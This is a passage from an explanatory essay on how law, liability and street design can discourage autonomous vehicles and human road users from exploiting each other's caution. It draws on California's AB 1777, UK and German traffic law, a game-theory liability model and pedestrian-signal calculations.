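The notice carries no fine. The bill that created it, AB 1777, originally provided for ordinary tickets, but its author, Phil Ting, removed them in August 2024. He told Mission Local that tickets would become a cost of doing business for billion-dollar companies. The Judicial Council of California (2024), which runs the state's courts, had also objected that traffic penalties are designed for individuals. A court can suspend a person's licence or take money from their wages, but it can do neither to a manufacturer. Peter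 Finn of the Teamsters, a union that represents commercial drivers, replied that ordinary Californians would love to get a courtesy note instead of an expensive ticket.

#### Fines or permits?

Parking tickets partly support Ting's view, because companies do have to pay those. Waymo received 4,178 in San Francisco in 2025 and another 4,131 by July 19, 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). Together the fines totaled $957,008, or about $115 each. The 2026 fines cost about $2 per car per day across the roughly 1,200 cars Waymo runs in the Bay Area.

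The number of tickets per car doesn't seem to have fallen either. Waymo had about 800 cars in the area in August 2025 and received about 80 tickets a week that year, or one per car every ten weeks. In 2026 the rate was closer to one every eight weeks. This comparison is rough, since the fleet grew during both years and not all the cars work in San Francisco. It also doesn't show how many tickets Waymo would have received without the fines.

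Fines for moving violations have an extra weakness because police see so few of the violations. Suppose that breaking a rule saves a robotaxi 20 seconds, worth 17 cents at $30 an hour, and that police catch one violation in 10,000. A $250 fine then costs the company an average of 2.5 cents per violation. A human driver faces the same odds but can also lose their licence.

Under rules adopted in April 2026, the California DMV can limit a company's permission to operate by cutting the number of cars it runs, restricting where and when they drive, or requiring a person to be in the car. It can do so immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard". *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) quotes that phrase from the November order against Waymo. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has fixed the problem.

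Such an order can hurt a company much more than a ticket. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the November order covered only California, but Waymo stopped its freeway rides in every market. This was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had interrupted its freeway rides in California.

But a notice has no effect on a company unless the DMV acts on it. Critics quoted by Land Line pointed out that AB 1777 doesn't specify what happens to a company that receives a notice or fails to report one. Under the DMV's later rules, a company that fails to report a notice can lose its permit. For companies that receive notices, Groveman says only that the department "may" restrict or suspend them after repeated violations. The state could have fined companies for each violation and also reviewed their permits when violations formed a pattern,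 though the courts would have needed a new way to collect the fines.

The rules also require whole fleets to give way. In an emergency, local officials can close an area to AVs electronically, and a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of the message (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A city can't expect such an order to reach every human driver.

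### Does any law reach lawful discourtesy?

No law can ban lawful discourtesy, because the ban would make it unlawful. But some discourtesy that California permits is an offence in other countries.

California requires a manufacturer to certify that its cars will comply with the Vehicle Code and local ordinances, except when safety requires otherwise. The DMV can restrict a permit because of risk, false information or breaches of its rules. An officer has no grounds to issue a notice to a car that signals and leaves a safe distance but never lets anyone in. State law does require a few courtesies. For example, on a two-lane road where passing is unsafe, a slow vehicle with five or more others lined up behind it must pull off at the next suitable place.

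The new reporting rules are unlikely to reveal pushy driving by AVs, either. Companies have to report hard braking only by their own cars, so the data may include an AV braking because a driver cut it off, but not a driver braking because an AV cut in. The reports could therefore help show whether people exploit AVs, but they would provide almost no evidence of whether AVs exploit people.

#### Britain's careful and competent driver

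The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make AVs at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Act uses this phrase to set a level of safety, not of consideration for other road users, though careful drivers are often considerate. A car could meet the standard while taking every gap in traffic and never letting another driver in.

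The Act also discourages some discourteous driving through its approval rules. To gain approval, a self-driving car must have an acceptably low risk of committing traffic infractions, meaning acts that would be offences if a person were driving. Driving without reasonable consideration for others is one such offence if it inconveniences somebody. Examples in the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance include misusing a lane to avoid queuing and braking without good cause. A self-driving car that habitually jumped queues or kept stopping for no reason could therefore put its approval at risk. The company behind the car, rather than a passenger, would answer to the regulator, which can impose fines.

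Insurers may expect more of automated cars than the law requires. Ricci and colleagues cite twelve criteria for safe automated driving from Thatcham Research, the British insurers' research centre. One is that a car should show "consideration and courtesy for other road users". Insurers could charge discourteous fleets higher premiums, but they have little reason to unless discourtesy also leads to claims.

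Germany has the widest rule of these three countries. The first section of its traffic code forbids all road users from hindering or inconveniencing others more than is unavoidable in the circumstances. The rule applies to pedestrians and cyclists as well as drivers, so in principle it covers both a person who steps out to make an AV stop and an AV that pushes in.

Even that rule is hard to apply to free-riding, because free-riding shows only over many encounters, and police and courts judge one manoeuvre at a time. Nobody keeps a record of every encounter for a human driver, but a company could keep one for its fleet. A regulator could require companies, as a condition of their permits, to count the gaps their cars accept and offer in heavy traffic and to explain any large difference. Companies would reasonably object that no human driver has ever had to follow such a rule about courtesy,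 although a company, unlike a human driver, can control a thousand cars.

### Liability when the other side is careful

Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care because someone else will bear the consequences or prevent the harm. If AVs avoid crashes that other people's carelessness would have caused, those people have less reason to be careful.

Di, Chen and Talley (2019), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, model this as a game with three levels. A lawmaker decides how to divide the blame for crashes. A manufacturer then decides how much to spend on its AVs' sensors, and better sensors count as more care. Human drivers see the result and choose how carefully to drive. Taking more care requires money from the manufacturer and effort from the driver.

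In their basic version, the chance that an encounter ends in a crash is

1 / (10*a* + 10*h* + 1),

where *a* is the AV's level of care and *h* is the human driver's. Each side's care prevents fewer crashes when the other side is already careful. If *a* is 0.5, a driver who raises *h* from 0.5 to 1 cuts the chance of a crash from 9.1% to 6.3%. If *a* is 2, the same effort cuts it only from 3.8% to 3.2%.

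#### A rule for sharing fault

The lawmaker in the model sets a standard of care for each side, *S*ₐ for AVs and *S*ₕ for human drivers. After a crash, the human driver's share of the loss is

(*S*ₕ/*h*) / (*S*ₕ/*h* + *S*ₐ/*a*),

and the manufacturer pays the rest. A driver who takes less care pays a larger share, and so does one who faces a stricter standard. Suppose the AV's care is 2 and the driver's is 1. With equal standards, the driver pays 67% of the loss. If the human standard is twice as strict as the AV's, the driver pays 80%, and if it is half as strict, 50%.

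These are the driver's expected costs with equal standards, as a percentage of the loss from one crash (Di and colleagues also let care reduce the severity of a crash, which this leaves out):

| AV's care | Driver's care | Chance of a crash | Driver's share | Driver's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.1% | 50% | 4.55% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6.3% | 33% | 2.08% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.8% | 80% | 3.08% |
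| 2 | 1 | 3.2% | 67% | 2.15% |

Extra care saves the driver about 2.5 points against a careless AV but only 0.9 against a careful one, so a careful AV gives the driver less reason to be careful. The liability rule weakens this moral hazard but doesn't remove it. If the manufacturer had to pay for every crash, extra care would not reduce the driver's liability, and fear of injury would be the driver's only reason to take it.

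#### What the simulations found

Di and colleagues first treated both sides equally and varied the share of AVs on the road. As this share rose to about 70%, the manufacturer made its cars more careful and human drivers became less careful around them. Beyond that point, better sensors were no longer worth their cost to the manufacturer, and both trends reversed slightly. Drivers always took less care with AVs than with one another. Crashes still fell as AVs spread, so in this model human carelessness offset only part of the safety gain.

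When the manufacturer in the model instead put much more weight on the price of sensors than on crashes, it built AVs that were less careful than human drivers. People then had to drive more carefully to compensate, and total crashes rose until AVs made up about 40% of traffic. The manufacturer was benefiting from other drivers' caution, which is the closest the model comes to an AV exploiting people.

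The lawmaker's best rule was stricter for human drivers while AVs made up less than half of traffic, and stricter for AVs after that. A standard five times as strict for AVs made human drivers careless whatever the share of AVs. The best rule wasn't much better than equal treatment, though, and it slightly increased crashes while AVs were in the minority, because the lawmaker also considered the burden of taking care.

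These results are better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size, because the formulas and parameters were chosen partly so that the game would have a single solution. The comparison with real data also contains an error: it lists the human crash rate as 0.08, but 69 crashes in 8,295 incidents is a rate of 0.008. Drivers in the model always know whether they are facing an AV, while on a real road that depends on what the car looks like.

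#### What liability can't reach

Liability deters people only through the risk of a crash, so it deters them less when an AV is better at braking. Suppose that cutting in saves a driver 10 seconds, worth 8 cents at $30 an hour. If one cut-in in 100,000 leads to a crash that costs the driver $20,000, the expected cost is 20 cents, and a calculating driver won't cut in. If the car behind is an AV that avoids nine out of ten of those crashes, the expected cost falls to 2 cents and cutting in becomes worthwhile, even though the driver would take all the blame for a crash. When nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged, the AV's passengers can hardly sue over a few lost seconds.

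Making the AV company pay for everything would therefore be a mistake, but so would making an injured pedestrian prove what went wrong in a neural network. British law tries to avoid both. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a car that causes an accident while driving itself pays the victim first and can then recover the money from the manufacturer. If the victim was partly at fault, the insurer pays less. Victims don't have to fight a technology company in court, but they still bear some of the cost of their own carelessness.

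### Should people be able to tell which cars are AVs?

According to 2016 press reports cited by Paschalidis and Chen, Volvo planned to leave its first AVs unmarked so that other drivers wouldn't challenge them. The head of Mercedes-Benz USA said that human drivers would bully AVs unless the cars were more aggressive.

Human drivers and pedestrians are less likely to exploit AVs if they can't tell which cars are AVs. Suppose people think that one car in ten is an AV that always stops, and that half of the other drivers would stop. They would then expect an unmarked car to stop 55% of the time, which is far too low to risk stepping out. Labelling the car as an AV raises that to nearly 100%. In the virtual-reality crossing experiment, this kind of certainty made people walk.

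The direct evidence on Volvo's worry is mixed. In the TRL simulator study, drivers also made more false starts when AVs were easier to recognise, as Paschalidis and Chen report. But the American highway study found no significant increase in cut-ins when a car had large "self-driving" markings.

Laboratory games suggest that disclosing that a partner is a bot can reduce cooperation even when no one is in danger. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a human or a bot, and told some of them the truth about their partner and others a lie. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but only when people thought the bots were human. People who knew they were playing a bot stayed biased against it even after many rounds of cooperative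 play.

These results are weak grounds for making AVs pass as human-driven. The bots lost an advantage over human partners, but that doesn't show that people singled them out for exploitation. A pedestrian who mistakes an AV for an ordinary car may also wait for a nod from a driver who isn't there, or wave on a car that can't read the gesture. The deception wouldn't last either, because people would soon learn which models drive themselves, and today's robotaxis carry conspicuous sensors.

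The public seems to want self-driving vehicles to be labelled. In a British survey of about 4,800 people that Jack Stilgoe of University College London described in 2022, 87% agreed that it must be clear to other road users if a vehicle is driving itself, compared with 44% of a smaller group of experts. Regulators have required less. California's rules call for an indicator inside the cabin and a note on the registration card, neither of which helps pedestrians. But Mercedes-Benz announced in December 2023 that California and Nevada had approved turquoise exterior lights to show when its cars were driving themselves.

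Labels also restrain operators, which people who argue for hiding AVs tend to overlook. If nobody can tell that a car belongs to a fleet, a driver it cuts off will blame a stranger. With a label, people can complain to the company, police know where to send the notice, and researchers can compare AVs with other cars at the same junction. A fleet name and a car number would be enough for this. They would help a distant pedestrian pick out a cautious car less than a bright roof light would, although the difference would be small on a familiar robotaxi.

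### Streets that settle whose turn it is

Where two lanes become one, a merge-in-turn rule like Germany's restrains both AVs and human drivers by requiring cars to alternate. A ramp signal that releases one car at a time has a similar effect, because drivers on the freeway then meet single cars rather than a column. In both cases, it is clear to drivers what they must do for each other and to police what counts as a violation.

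Another option is to give AVs and human drivers separate lanes. When Di and colleagues simulated this, the manufacturer fitted cheaper sensors because it no longer had to worry about crashes with people, and total crashes were higher than on shared roads until AVs made up about 60% of traffic. That result depends on the manufacturer being able to build a less careful car for its own lane, but a real AV would have to leave the lane at some point and drive among other traffic. Separate lanes would also do nothing for pedestrians who want to cross them.

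#### Barriers and police

Railings along the pavement stop people from stepping out in front of AVs, but they restrain only pedestrians and delay them far longer than stepping out would delay a car. If the nearest gap is 50 metres away, someone who wants to reach the shop opposite has to walk an extra 100 metres, which takes over a minute, while stepping out would have delayed a car by about 4 seconds.

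Enforcement can work if it is intense enough. In the virtual-reality experiment, a police officer greatly reduced crossing in front of AVs, but that officer caught people half the time. California, where the largest robotaxi company began, has instead limited enforcement. Since 2023, under the Freedom to Walk Act, police there may stop a pedestrian for crossing illegally only if a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of a collision. An approaching AV with plenty of room to stop arguably poses no such danger, so police have the least power over pedestrians who are most certain the car will stop.

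That may be the right outcome. Police time is expensive, and a ban on crossing would protect the company's schedule more than anyone's safety.

#### Signals and priority

A signal-controlled crossing gives each side a turn, and whether the turns are fair depends on the timing. Take a street with 8 cars a minute, one person in each. Pedestrians and cars arrive at random, and pedestrians obey the signal. These are the total waits for every minute that the street is open (under the last arrangement, each pedestrian stops one car for 4 seconds):

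| Pedestrians per minute | Arrangement | Pedestrians' total wait | Car occupants' total wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Signal gives pedestrians 15 seconds in every 60 | 338 s | 15 s |
| 20 | Signal gives pedestrians 15 seconds in every 30 | 75 s | 30 s |
| 2 | Signal gives pedestrians 15 seconds in every 60 | 34 s | 15 s |
| 2 | Pedestrians have priority | 0 s | 8 s |

The first signal keeps pedestrians from holding up cars, but their total wait is more than 20 times that of the people in the cars. A pedestrian who ignores it and walks in front of an AV is breaking a rule, but one that heavily favors people in cars. With the second signal, car occupants wait twice as long as with the first, but the total wait for everyone falls from 353 seconds to 105.

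On the quiet street, giving pedestrians priority works better for both groups than the signal does. On the busy street, cars would hardly move under that rule, because a pedestrian arrives every 3 seconds on average and each one holds up traffic for 4 seconds. A company whose fleet is stuck on such a street has a fair case for a signal, but not for a railing.

Lower speed limits restrain cars, but they also reduce the time a car loses when it yields, including when someone takes advantage of it. A car that brakes to a stop and speeds up again at 2 metres per second squared loses about 7 seconds if it was doing 50 km/h, but only 4 if it was doing 30. The slower car also needs less room to stop, which protects a pedestrian who has misjudged it.

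Giving pedestrians priority changes what counts as exploitation. When Britain was considering this for people waiting to cross at junctions, Ricci and colleagues asked whether AVs would have to become more deferential, and what would happen if people took advantage. The Highway Code adopted the change in January 2022, and now says drivers should give way to pedestrians waiting to cross a road that the driver is turning into. This is advice rather than law, so pedestrians can't count on drivers to give way.

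An AV that always followed the advice would delay its passengers more than a typical driver would. If a company responded by making its cars less likely to stop at those junctions, it would take away priority that pedestrians should have under the Code.
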